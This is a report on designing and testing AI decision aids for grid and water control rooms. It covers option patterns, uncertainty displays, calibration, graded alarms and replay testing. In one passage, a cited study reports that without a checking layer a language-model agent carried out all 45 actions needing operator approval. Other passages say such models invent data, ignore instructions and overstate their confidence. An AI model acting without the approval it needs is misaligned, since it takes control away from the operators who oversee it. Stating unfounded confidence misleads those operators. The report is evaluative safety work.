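The best number of options depends on how far away the problem is. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, set out three patterns for TenneT:

| | Near real time | Within the day | A day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Time pressure | High | Medium | Low |
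| Result | One plan | A set of staggered plans | Plans for several scenarios |
| Operator's part | Narrow the search and carry out the plan | Set priorities and build up the plans | Compare forecasts and look for patterns |

In near-real-time use, a line has already gone out. The operator has the software search one region for less than five minutes, looks at the results and adopts a plan. The software may still show some trade-offs, but the aim is to settle on one action quickly.

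During the day, operators plan in stages. An operator might commit to a new arrangement at one substation, ask the software what congestion remains, and plan to switch a second substation only if the afternoon turns out worse than expected. The software keeps testing the plan against new forecasts and alerts the operator when the plan no longer works.

A day ahead, different weather forecasts may imply congestion in different places. The operator picks two such forecasts, gets plans for each, and has the software test each plan against the other forecast. If one plan works for both, the operator can keep it in reserve and wait.

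This division is a sensible design proposal, but nobody has compared the three patterns with alternatives in a trial. It came from two think-aloud sessions in the control room, followed by design work. Koster's thesis describes the fieldwork as two half-shifts with eight operators present, four of whom Koster spoke to.

One incident from those shifts also suggests that uncertainty is not always low near real time. Load on part of the grid reached 110% of its limit although the forecast showed no congestion there. At 120%, the operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, and neither was good enough. The operator knew what was overloaded but had to search several systems to find out why. Forecasts arrived only every one to three hours, so a tool that relied on them would have had no plan ready. The single plan needs to use live measurements, and it should include the likely cause of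 the overload if the software can find it.

Koster also saw that operators dealing with live congestion had no time to explore anything else. A tool that offers 20 plans the evening before should not show the same screen during an emergency.

### Language-model assistants

Large language models have made the third form, an answer on request, much more practical. An operator can ask "Can we take line 7 out at 14:00?" without knowing which program to open.

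The California grid operator CAISO uses such a system in live operations to review planned outages. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night it goes through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags unusual ones. It also answers questions about procedures with citations, and another part watches critical outages and sends alerts without being asked. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system, and gives times but no error rates. Without those, we can't tell how often the software passes a request that conflicts with another outage, which would make its speed of little use.

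Language models are bad at being their own calculators. At the conference session Khuhro reports on, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that they invent types of data that don't exist and sometimes ignore instructions. Developers therefore have the model call ordinary engineering software. For the question about line 7, the process might run like this:

1. The model chooses a program for simulating outages and fills in the line and the time.
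2. A separate layer of software checks that the program is on an approved list and that the inputs are valid.
3. The program removes line 7 from a model of the grid, calculates the flows, and repeats this for the loss of each other element.
4. The layer puts the results into the answer, for instance a highest loading of 97%.

The same check works on the assistant's own proposals. If it suggests splitting a busbar, the program makes that change in the simulation and tests whether the grid would still meet the N-1 rule.

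Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a design like this on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. The main model succeeded in 93.7% of 590 test runs and failed in about 37. Every number in its answers came from the engineering software. When the researchers removed the checking layer, the software's results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of answers, and the model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed an operator's approval. The layer takes at most 16 milliseconds per request, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

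These tests measured the software, not what operators did with the answers. They included deliberately misleading requests and data, which makes the result more convincing than a test on easy questions. Even so, a correctly calculated number can answer the wrong question. If the model picks 14:00 tomorrow when the operator meant today, every check in the list will pass. The answer should therefore state what was calculated: "Line 7 out, today 14:00 to 16:00, forecast of 11:30."

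Operators also have to suspect a problem before they can ask for advice about it, and checking the advice doesn't remove this weakness. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 would not have asked an assistant whether their alarms were frozen. On-request advice can therefore complement unprompted warnings but can't replace them.

### Fluent but wrong explanations

The checking layer guards against wrong numbers, but in the Greek system the language model still writes the explanation for them. Suppose the assistant reports that line B will reach 108% at 17:00 because wind output in the north is falling. The simulation confirms the 108% but has not tested the reason. If the real cause is a busbar that a maintenance crew left split, an operator who believes the explanation may wait for the wind to pick up.

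A mistake in the explanation is harder to catch than a wrong number, because the explanation sounds like something a knowledgeable colleague would say and appears next to a correct figure. An operator who checks the figure may feel they have checked the whole message. A language model can also describe a bad plan as smoothly as a good one, so the operator can't judge the plan by the quality of the writing.

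*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between stories that justify a result after the fact and explanations that provide testable evidence. Control-room software can often turn such a story into a testable explanation. To test the claim about wind, it can rerun the simulation with the wind output restored. If line B still reaches 107%, wind accounts for only one percentage point, and the software should withhold the explanation. If closing the busbar in the simulation lowers the loading to 85%, the operator has the cause and a possible remedy.

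Where no such test exists, the assistant should give the result without a reason, or clearly mark the reason as a guess. When it cites a procedure, it should also show the operator the cited passage alongside the answer, because even a real citation may not support the sentence it follows.

### Accepting or declining doses at wastewater plants

Wastewater plants mostly use the simplest form, a single recommendation. Operators decide how much chemical to add and how hard to run the blowers, which supply air to the bacteria that break down the waste. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes software that learns from a plant's records and sends a recommended setting to the operator's phone or tablet. The operator accepts or declines it, and the software records the answer.

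| Plant | Recommendation | Share followed | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woonsocket, Rhode Island | Ferric chloride, to remove phosphorus | About 40% at first | 15% of the chemical |
| Vancouver, Washington | Polymer, to remove water from sludge | Over 70% | 10% of the chemical |
| Pima County, Arizona | Blower settings | 90% | 10–20% of blower power |
| Pima County, Arizona | Disinfectant dose | Nearly 100% | 49% of the chemical |

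A single recommendation suits this work because the decision comes up several times a day, the adjustments are usually small, and the operator can reverse them at the next round. A plant in Wilmington, Delaware, sends eight recommendations a day. If operators spent ten minutes weighing options for each one, that would take 80 minutes a day.

The savings are plausible, since operators had been adding extra chemical to be safe, but the evidence is weak. Employees of the engineering company Jacobs wrote the article, and none of the plants had a comparison group. The Woonsocket figures are also hard to reconcile. If operators had followed 40% of the recommendations throughout and changed nothing the rest of the time, the recommendations they followed would have had to cut the dose by 37.5% on average to save 15% overall. More likely, operators followed a larger share of the recommendations later,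 or began using less chemical on their own.

The acceptance rates are even weaker evidence of whether the advice was right, although the Pima County plant did stay within its permit throughout. Rising acceptance could reflect growing trust, as the article interprets it, but operators who had stopped checking would also accept nearly everything. Checking is difficult because laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days. At eight recommendations a day, a Wilmington operator would receive another 8 to 24 before learning whether the first one was safe.

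The operator can immediately check evidence from the plant's own records, such as how similar flows responded to a similar dose. This check works best for doses the plant has used often. If operators have always added plenty of disinfectant, the records will contain few of the low doses that the software might recommend to save money. Each recommendation should therefore show how many similar cases it is based on, and the plant should lower its doses in small steps.

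Operators can influence the trade-offs without comparing options every time. Operators at the Woodland-Davis water agency in California asked to be able to choose between two aims, one based on water clarity and the other on how much water each filter handles before it needs cleaning. Once they have chosen an aim, the aid only needs to give one recommendation for each dose.

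## How to show uncertainty

A decision aid needs two probabilities to decide whether to recommend an action: that the problem exists and that the remedy will work. The operator needs to see both separately, along with the time left to act, because a single confidence figure can't show all three.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

An operator may need to know how sure the adviser is about each of these:

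- **Whether there is a problem.** This is a probability, such as a 95% chance of a burst.
- **How it will develop.** This is a range of times or values. If a tank holds 4,000 cubic metres and is losing between 400 and 800 an hour, it will be empty in 5 to 10 hours.
- **Whether the proposed action will work.** This is a probability too, but it only applies if the problem exists.

An adviser that displays only a single confidence figure doesn't show which part of its recommendation is uncertain, or how long the water in the tank will last. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a burst and a 50% chance that closing valve 12 would isolate it. The chance that closing the valve is right is about 48%. It is also about 48% if a burst is only 50% likely but valve 12 would almost certainly isolate it. In the first case the operator should look for a better valve, and in the second the operator should find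 out whether there is a burst.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an adviser is calibrated, problems occur in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance. Engineers can check this by sorting old forecasts by their stated probability and counting what happened. In this invented record, an adviser forecast whether a line would overload within the hour:

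| Stated chance | Overloads, all forecasts | In ordinary weather | In storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 900 (8%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 30% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 72 of 270 (27%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 70% | 70 of 100 (70%) | 61 of 90 (68%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

A decision aid can be perfectly calibrated overall and still underestimate risk in storms. For example, events it gives a 10% chance might happen 30% of the time in a storm. If storms account for only a tenth of these forecasts, slightly overestimating the risk in ordinary weather would cancel out the error in the overall figure. The same can happen in rare grid states, such as when two lines are out for maintenance.

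Splitting the aid's record by weather and grid state helps only if each group has enough cases. If overloads follow nine of ten storm forecasts that each gave a 70% chance, the aid seems to understate the risk considerably. But even if the 70% were accurate, nine or more overloads would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Lines overloaded in 260 of the 1,400 cases, so an adviser that gave a 19% chance every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help operators tell which cases were riskier. Confidence is useful when it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Learning to Trust* (2026) simulated an AI that was right only half the time, but whose confidence scores would let an ideal observer tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time.

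### Conformal prediction

For a forecast of load or flow, operators need a range more than a probability. *Conformal prediction* builds one from the forecasting model's past errors. For a city's load at 18:00, it could work like this:

1. Engineers train the model but hold back 99 days of data.
2. They run the model on those days and record how far each forecast was from the actual load.
3. They sort the 99 errors by size. For a range that should contain the actual load 90% of the time, they take the 90th smallest error, say 42 megawatts.
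4. When the model forecasts 800 megawatts for tomorrow, the adviser shows 758 to 842.

With n held-out errors and a desired coverage of c, the general rule is to take the error at rank

(n + 1) × c, rounded up.

Tomorrow's error could fall below all 99 old errors, above all of them, or in any gap between two, which makes 100 possible positions. If every position is equally likely, the new error will be no larger than the 90th smallest old error in 90 cases out of 100. This holds even for a poor model, but its range will be wide.

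This assumes that tomorrow is *exchangeable* with the held-out days, meaning that it comes from the same mix of conditions and could have been any one of them. This assumption fails when conditions change. Suppose a new data centre adds 50 megawatts that the model doesn't account for. If the old errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the actual load would now fall inside the range only about 38% of the time, although the screen would still show 90%.

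Engineers can calculate the range from recent errors alone, or widen it after each miss, but both remedies work only after some forecasts have failed. If the adviser detects unfamiliar inputs, it should withdraw the range or mark it as unreliable.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all days. If one day in ten is stormy, the range could contain the load on 95% of ordinary days but only 45% of storm days and still average 90%. A separate range for storm days would solve this, but it needs enough storms on record. With 12, the highest coverage the method can guarantee is 12/13, or 92%. A 99% range would need at least 99.

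### Numbers, words, ranges and scenarios

Suppose the lines that supply the city can carry 830 megawatts. The adviser could show the risk in several ways:

| Display | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "12% chance of overload at 18:00" | Operators can compare risks | Looks precise even if calibration is poor |
| Word | "Overload possible at 18:00" | Quick to read | One operator may take "possible" as 10% and another as 40% |
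| Range | "758 to 842 MW; limit 830" | Shows how much margin is left | Doesn't show how likely the top end is |
| Scenario set | Three load curves for the evening | Shows when trouble could come | Slowest to read |
| Graded warning | "Possible" or "likely", with different sounds | Shows what to check first | Operators may ignore the lower grade |

If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve, the number and the range describe the same forecast. An operator who sees 842 beside a limit of 830 could easily overestimate the 12% chance of an overload. When the operator needs to know the chance of crossing a limit, the adviser should state it.

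Scenarios are worth the time to read when several conditions change together. If a windy front may arrive at either 14:00 or 20:00, each possibility could overload a line at a different hour. Averaging the two gives moderate wind all afternoon and no overload, which matches neither scenario. TenneT's day-ahead design avoids this mistake by testing plans against more than one forecast.

Words for probability are safe only if everyone uses the same scale. A utility could define "possible" as 10 to 40% and "likely" as anything higher, and show the number beside the word.

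### Experiments with graded warnings

Researchers have tested graded warnings, or *likelihood alarms*, since the 1980s. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested only four people, who tracked a target while monitoring a display of four numbers. An alarm indicated how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. The researchers found that grading the alarm could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

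*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports a larger test, with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey's team also used to study the cry-wolf effect. Half had a simple alarm for faulty containers. The other half got the same number of alerts, divided into 16 high-grade ones, of which 14 were right, and 52 low-grade ones, which were right much less often. Some people in each group could check a container before deciding.

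| Response | Simple alarm | High grade | Low grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, when they couldn't check | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted without checking, when they could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked, when they could | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Graded alerts led to fewer wrong decisions when people couldn't check the alerts. When people could check them, grading made no difference to their errors, but they checked less often. In both situations, people with graded alerts got more of their other work done.

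However, grading only moved the cry-wolf effect to the low-grade alerts. People who couldn't check these alerts ignored about seven in ten of them. A real burst that an adviser labels "possible" may therefore get less attention than it would with a plain warning.

In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) had 60 students control a simplified process with alarms for two faults. One fault could make the readings for the other misleading. The simple alarms were right half the time. In the graded system, an "Alarm" was right 90% of the time and a "Warning" 10% of the time.

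Students scored 0.92 with graded alarms and 0.47 with simple ones at deciding which alarms to answer for the first fault, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That gap was nearly inevitable, because nothing about a simple alarm showed whether it was true. Students' scores for diagnosing the fault after looking at the readings are more informative. These were also higher with graded alarms than with simple ones, at 0.97 versus 0.92 for the first fault and 0.76 versus 0.66 for the harder second fault. But Ragsdale and colleagues also found that some students with graded alarms skipped the readings for the first fault, which made the second harder to judge.

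Grading alerts may also work less well than warning less often. The Berlin laboratory behind the chemical-plant experiment later compared four systems with the same underlying detector, using 60 students who had no way to check the alerts. A single alarm with a stricter threshold, which was right 69% of the time, produced the best results. It missed more faults than the other systems, but students followed it so consistently that fewer faults went unrepaired. When the system had four grades, including silence, most students ignored the lowest alerts and half responded to nearly all of the middle ones, so many were in practice using only two grades.

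Faults occurred in 30% of the containers, far more often than bursts or grid failures occur, so a control room can't take its threshold from these results. They do suggest that two grades of warning are enough. A utility considering two grades should compare them with a single stricter threshold as well as with its present system.

### Does showing an AI's confidence improve decisions?

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that confidence scores can improve people's decisions if the scores reliably track whether the AI is right. This is plausible, because operators could then check only the doubtful cases. Recent trials give the claim only limited support.

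In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI that was sometimes certain and sometimes not. They noticed the difference, but their confidence in their own decisions changed little, averaging about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. They were almost as confident when the advice was wrong (5.7) as when it was right (5.8).

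People can still reject good advice when they know how accurate an AI is overall. In a small trial in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right in 37.0% of cases on their own and 49.8% after seeing its answer, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8%.

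Neither trial involved control-room operators, who get to know a system over months. Still, a utility shouldn't assume that adding a confidence percentage to each recommendation will make operators check the ones that need checking.

### How reliable is a language model's stated confidence?

When someone asks a language-model assistant how sure it is, the figure it gives is generated the same way as the rest of its text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often its own answers are right.

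The confidence figures that language models give tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and very overconfident on hard ones.

In one set of questions, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and give the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables provide the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2%, but the true average was 9.6%. Over the whole set, models that reason step by step before answering gave chances much closer to the true ones. Their average stated chance was 53.5%, against a true average of 54.2%. For the other models, the figures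 were 66.5% and 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared error that Kornowicz also used, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best scored 0.103, and the worst, which was also one of the newest from its maker, scored 0.367.

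The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. The one human tester answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for the most accurate model, but scored 0.105, almost level with the best models. Stating 70.5% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the tester evidently had a good idea of which answers were guesses.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This may be a particular problem for utilities, because software that must stay on the company's own computers, like SEA-IT, may have to use a small model.

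A model's internal values may provide better confidence estimates than the ones it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these values contain a well-calibrated signal of whether the model's answer is right, but that its stated confidence is almost unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal made it considerably more reliable. The adjustment requires access to the internal values, which a utility that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

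For most questions about the grid or the plant, the assistant should pass on a probability from forecasting software whose errors engineers have measured rather than produce its own, just as it should take line loadings from a simulator. When only the language model can answer a question, such as which procedure applies, the utility should test the model's stated confidence on real questions, look at the hard ones separately, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

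### Monash University's study of control-room displays

Any display of uncertainty has to fit on already crowded screens. *Control Room of the Future: Stage 5* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues at Monash University, 2026) describes those screens. The team tracked the eye movements of two AEMO staff, one with two years' experience and one with five, through three one-hour training scenarios.

The two operators each had seven screens and arranged them differently. During a two-and-a-half-minute investigation of a line trip, the more experienced operator switched between windows 14 times. The team also audited 49 displays from the main programs. Most were tables of text and numbers, and the 49 displays together used at least 15 contrasting colours on five background colours.

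The study ends with 25 design guidelines, four of which concern AI. Designers should:

- show visually how the AI reached its result, for example with confidence indicators
- give confidence levels or ranges instead of a single result
- match the detail to the user's knowledge
- start with a summary and let the user open the rest

These four guidelines come from earlier research, and the Monash team did not test them on operators. The team's observations are therefore more useful, though they cover only two people. A separate window for uncertainty would add to the switching between windows, so the uncertainty range belongs on the forecast itself. A sixteenth colour would be hard to interpret, and about 8% of Australian men have impaired colour vision. A band around the forecast line can show the range by its width, without relying on colour.

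Tests with operators may follow in Britain. NESO's *Future Operator Console* project planned to write guidelines on showing missing data and uncertainty, and to run experiments in a virtual control room. Its published interim results cover eyesight and symbols for alerts.

### Showing uncertainty when time is short

Operators in an emergency may not have time to study a range, and some may ignore it. Kornowicz's participants took longer when they had evidence to read, and many people in the Berlin experiment ignored the finer grades. But the simpler graded alerts left people more time for other work. How much extra time a display takes depends on its form, and a range is worth reading only if it could change what the operator does.

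Designers can therefore ask whether the operator would act differently at the two ends of the range. Take the forecast of 758 to 842 megawatts again:

- If the limit is 900, both ends are safe and the adviser can stay silent.
- If the limit is 700, both ends are too high. The adviser only needs to give the consequence: "Load will exceed the limit at 18:00."
- If the limit is 830, the ends call for different actions. The operator has to decide whether to pay for a power station that may not be needed, so the adviser should show the range and the chance of an overload.

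A category works best when several uncertain problems appear at once and the operator has to choose which to check first. "Likely" and "possible" are enough for that choice, and the operator can then open the numbers for the one they choose.

With a filling vessel, the early end of the range matters most. If at 14:00 the vessel is forecast to reach its shutdown level in 7 to 12 minutes, and cutting the feed takes two, the adviser could write, "Shutdown possible from 14:07. Cut the feed now." The word "from" tells operators that 14:07 is the early end of the range. If the range has 90% coverage and errors are equally common in both directions, the vessel will reach that level after the stated time in about 19 cases out of 20. Operators who took 14:07 as the forecast would soon conclude that the adviser always exaggerates.

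Operators can most easily use uncertainty about an action when the aid presents it as an instruction for what to do if the action fails. For example, "Close valve 12. If pressure has not risen by 14:05, close valve 14" shows that the first step may not work, how the operator will know, and what to try next. With "Valve 12: 70%", the operator has to work out the check and the next step.

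## Tests on records and simulators

Engineers can test an adviser on the plant's past data and on simulated faults before any operator sees it. These tests put nobody at risk and can expose a bad design within days.

### Replaying past data

In a replay, engineers feed old measurements to the adviser as if the data were arriving live. A water company could test a burst detector on last year's records like this:

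1. Engineers fix the whole rule in writing, including the version of the model, the warning threshold, any delay and what counts as a burst. They choose these settings using earlier years only.
2. They run the software through the year in time order. At each step, it gets only the data that had arrived by then.
3. They match its warnings with the bursts in the repair log.
4. They count misses and false warnings per shift, and record the lead time of each correct warning.

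The second step is easy to get wrong because databases often keep corrected values. If a flow meter read 10% low in March and someone corrected the record in April, a replay on the corrected record uses data nobody had in March. Similarly, the replay needs the weather forecast available at the time, not the weather that followed.

Engineers can also go wrong by dividing the records at random into training and test data. Two readings taken five minutes apart in the same storm are nearly identical, so training a model on one makes the other a poor test. Lehna and colleagues avoided this problem with their predictor of grid failures by assigning each simulated week entirely to training or testing.

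The settings must stay fixed once the results are in. If engineers raise the threshold because the replay produced too many false warnings, they have tuned the adviser on last year's data and need another period to test it on. Testing many versions and picking the best causes the same problem. If 20 versions each truly miss 5% of events and their errors are independent, there is a better than even chance that at least one will miss no more than one event in a test of 100. A utility that picks that version should still expect it to miss about 5% of events in use.

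Engineers also have to decide when a warning counts as in time. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 17:00 and a power station needs 40 minutes to change its output, the last time to decide is 16:20. An operator who needs ten minutes to study the problem must have the warning by 16:10. A warning at 16:30 would be a miss if changing generation is the only remedy, but in time if the operator can split a busbar in five minutes.

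The result of the water company's replay might look like this, with two 12-hour shifts a day:

| Result | Number in the year |
|---|---|
| Bursts with a warning in time | 34 |
| Bursts with a warning that came too late | 3 |
| Bursts with no warning | 3 |
| False warnings | 438 |

The adviser missed six of 40 bursts, or 15%, and gave 0.6 false warnings a shift. About one warning in 13 concerned a real burst. An average lead time would add little. If half the warnings come two hours ahead and half five minutes ahead, the average is about an hour, but the five-minute warnings may be useless.

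### Warnings about events that operators prevented

Old records also contain problems that operators noticed by themselves and prevented. In a replay, the adviser warns at 14:00 that a line will reach 112% of its limit at 15:00. The log shows that an operator split a busbar at 14:20 and that the line peaked at 91%.

Engineers can check the warning by undoing the busbar split in a simulator and recalculating the flows with the actual generation and demand at 15:00. If the line reaches 111%, the problem was real, but if it reaches only 96%, the warning was false and the operator did not need to act.

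This works best for switching, because the power flows follow from known physics. If the operator instead told a power station to produce less, engineers also need to know what the station would have produced. For a chemical reactor, the simulation may be too rough to settle the matter. A utility should therefore give a range. For instance, a replay of a grid adviser might produce 200 warnings:

- 20 preceded an overload.
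- 90 preceded an operator's action, and no overload followed.
- 90 preceded neither.

Between 10% and 55% of these warnings were right. If simulations confirm 60 of the 90 overloads that may have been prevented, rule out 20 and are inconclusive for the other 10, the range narrows to between 40% and 45%.

Prevented events also distort training. Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026), in *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics*, warn that a model may learn never to predict overloads if its training data contains none because operators prevented them. The forecasts would seem accurate until an overload damaged equipment. Kok and colleagues recommend amending the data to show the load that would have occurred if nobody had acted.

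The time of the operator's action also matters. If the adviser would have warned at 14:00 and the operator acted at 14:20, the warning might have saved up to 20 minutes. If it would have warned only at 14:15, the operator had probably already seen the problem, so engineers should count that warning separately.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all checks that the software gets right. Suppose one check in 1,000 has a real problem. The detector that catches 95% of problems and gives a false warning in 2% of normal cases would have an accuracy of 98.0%, while broken software that never warned would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

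An artificial mix of cases, such as the one Lehna and colleagues used, makes warnings look more reliable than they would be in a control room. Testers can fix this by replaying every hour of a long period, including the uneventful ones, or by measuring the hit rate and the false-warning rate separately and recalculating the results for the real base rate.

Rates per check also need converting into messages per shift. An adviser that checks 50 districts every five minutes makes 7,200 checks in a 12-hour shift. A false-warning rate of 2% would produce 144 false warnings a shift, as many as the total number of alarms EEMUA recommends for a whole day.

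A good overall result can hide a type of event that the adviser nearly always misses:

| Type of event | Events | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pump failure | 170 | 1 |
| Burst main | 25 | 5 |
| Contamination | 5 | 4 |
| All | 200 | 10 |

This adviser catches 95% of events overall but only one in five cases of contamination, which could do the most harm. Overall figures can also hide busy periods. The water company's 438 false warnings average 0.6 per shift, but if 300 of them fell in 20 stormy shifts, operators got 15 in each of those shifts and about one every five shifts otherwise.

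Kok and colleagues propose splitting load forecast results by type of location, season, weather, day of the week and time of day. Their preliminary comparison of two forecasting models, using data from 55 points on a Dutch grid, also shows why one measure isn't enough. The average errors were about equal, but one model gave better probabilities for the range of possible loads. That difference could matter more than the average error for an adviser that warns when there is a small chance of an overload.

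### How many events a test needs

Splitting results quickly leaves small groups. If an adviser catches all ten contamination events in the records, that is encouraging but proves little. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of no misses in n independent events is

(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Unless n is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

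| Events, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A utility needs about 300 events without a miss to show that an adviser misses fewer than 1% of events. If the adviser misses one, the utility needs about 475. A company with 12 large bursts a year would take 25 years to record 300, and its network would change in that time. Companies can pool their records, but a burst in an old iron main may look different from one in a new plastic pipe.

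The events also have to be independent. Twenty bursts during one cold spell are closer to one event than to 20 if the same frost caused them all. Lehna and colleagues had 189,563 observations, but the number of simulated weeks, 1,662, is more relevant for judging how the predictor would do in new conditions. They took three observations from each failure, and the failures came from running three agents ten times each through those same weeks.

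False warnings are much easier to measure than misses, because a year of records contains thousands of normal hours. A utility will often know its adviser's false-warning rate quite precisely but have little idea how often the adviser misses a real problem. The utility should report the upper bound next to every miss rate, especially when the rate is zero.

### What simulated events add

A simulator can produce 300 bursts in an afternoon, and it can produce combinations of events missing from the records, such as a burst during a power cut. Engineers also know exactly when each simulated fault began, which repair logs often don't record.

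Testing recommendations depends on simulation even more than testing warnings does. If an operator closed valve 12 and the adviser would have proposed closing valve 14 instead, the records contain no result for valve 14, so engineers need a model of the pipes to calculate it. The rest of that day's records don't apply to the valve 14 case either, because they come from a network with valve 12 closed.

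*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents 39 standard tasks for electricity grids, built with the help of grid companies. The tasks use Grid2Op, RTE's simulator, and each covers a month in five-minute steps. All seven simulated grids include planned maintenance, and four also include unannounced outages, like those in the 2021 competition. The benchmark compares programs that operate the grid, but engineers could use the same outages to test an adviser.

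Kok and colleagues suggest starting with something far simpler, such as a load that follows a smooth daily wave with random noise added. Engineers then know the true probability of every load and can check whether the software estimates it correctly. They can add weather and realistic demand step by step. A method that fails on the simple wave isn't worth testing further, though passing is little evidence that it will work on a real grid.

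If an adviser catches 300 simulated bursts out of 300, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate, but only for bursts from that simulator. A simulator includes only the problems its designers thought of, and may omit stuck sensors, drifting clocks or valves that crews left half open. Marchesini and colleagues call more realistic simulators a necessary next step before real use. Even a basic fact such as how often equipment can switch without wearing out is still in dispute.

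Engineers can use the few real events to check the simulated ones. If the adviser catches 290 of 300 simulated bursts but only eight of 12 real ones, the simulated bursts are too easy. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

The exercises a utility uses to train its operators are another good source of test cases. Experienced trainers designed them around situations that people find hard, and the utility already knows what a good response looks like. Researchers in British air traffic control similarly test AI agents on scenarios that the regulator has certified, as well as on recorded traffic, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026).

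### AI4REALNET's tests

In 2020, Marot and colleagues noted that there was no standard protocol for testing AI assistants in control rooms. AI4REALNET has since written one for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. It has 62 measures and 12 scenarios, according to the project's report to the EU for the year to September 2025 (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*). The protocol covers technical performance, robustness and safety, and the balance between the AI and the human (CORDIS, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*). The project planned two rounds of tests, which it calls validation campaigns (AI4REALNET, *Evaluation and test protocols*).

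Many of the measures assess how well an agent runs a network. The measures most relevant to when an adviser should speak are its reliability when data are bad, its recovery afterwards, and the operator's workload and trust. Reliability and recovery can be measured without human participants.

Programs test the decision aids by imitating cyberattacks and equipment failures. For congestion management, the project's researchers alter the data that the agent receives but leave the simulated grid unchanged. For example, a reading might show a line at 80% of its capacity when it is really at 95%. *Robustness* means how little the agent's actions and score change in response. *Resilience* means how well and how quickly its performance recovers after a drop.

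Both definitions suit agents that act, so for an adviser engineers should translate them into messages. An invented test of the burst detector could give these results:

| Disturbance | Misses per 100 bursts | False warnings per shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.6 |
| One flow meter stuck for an hour | 24 | 0.7 |
| All flow readings 10% too high | 13 | 6 |
| All data 15 minutes late | 35 | 0.6 |

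High readings make the adviser catch slightly more bursts but give ten times as many false warnings. Late data make it miss more bursts, and operators would not be able to tell from the number of messages. A single robustness score could rate the two problems about equally, even though they need different repairs.

Steady output is not always a good sign either, because an adviser that ignored its inputs would be perfectly robust by this definition. When a meter sticks, the better response is to tell the operator that burst detection is off in that district.

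An adviser can take longer to recover from a fault than the fault itself lasted. The load-forecasting model that Kok and colleagues describe uses two weeks of past data for each prediction, so an hour of bad readings can stay among its inputs for two weeks after a technician has fixed the meter. The operator would see a working meter and might trust the adviser's silence too soon. A resilience test can measure this delay, and the adviser's coverage display should stay grey until the delay has passed.

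Published results are scarce. The 2025 report states that an agent trained to imitate good decisions beat agents trained by trial and error, but it doesn't give the margin or any figures for false warnings, misses or lead time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even GridOptions, which was already in a control room, still needed its uncertainty, robustness and reliability measured. Bessa planned to combine the project's components on a computer at RTE in April 2026.

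When results appear, readers should check whether they all come from one version of the software. Flatland Association's *Flatland Benchmarks* (2024), a test platform from one of the project's partners, combines results from different experiments in a validation campaign and features the best result for each benchmark. That is reasonable for comparing research methods. But if one version has the fewest misses and another the fewest false warnings, a utility won't get both results from either version.

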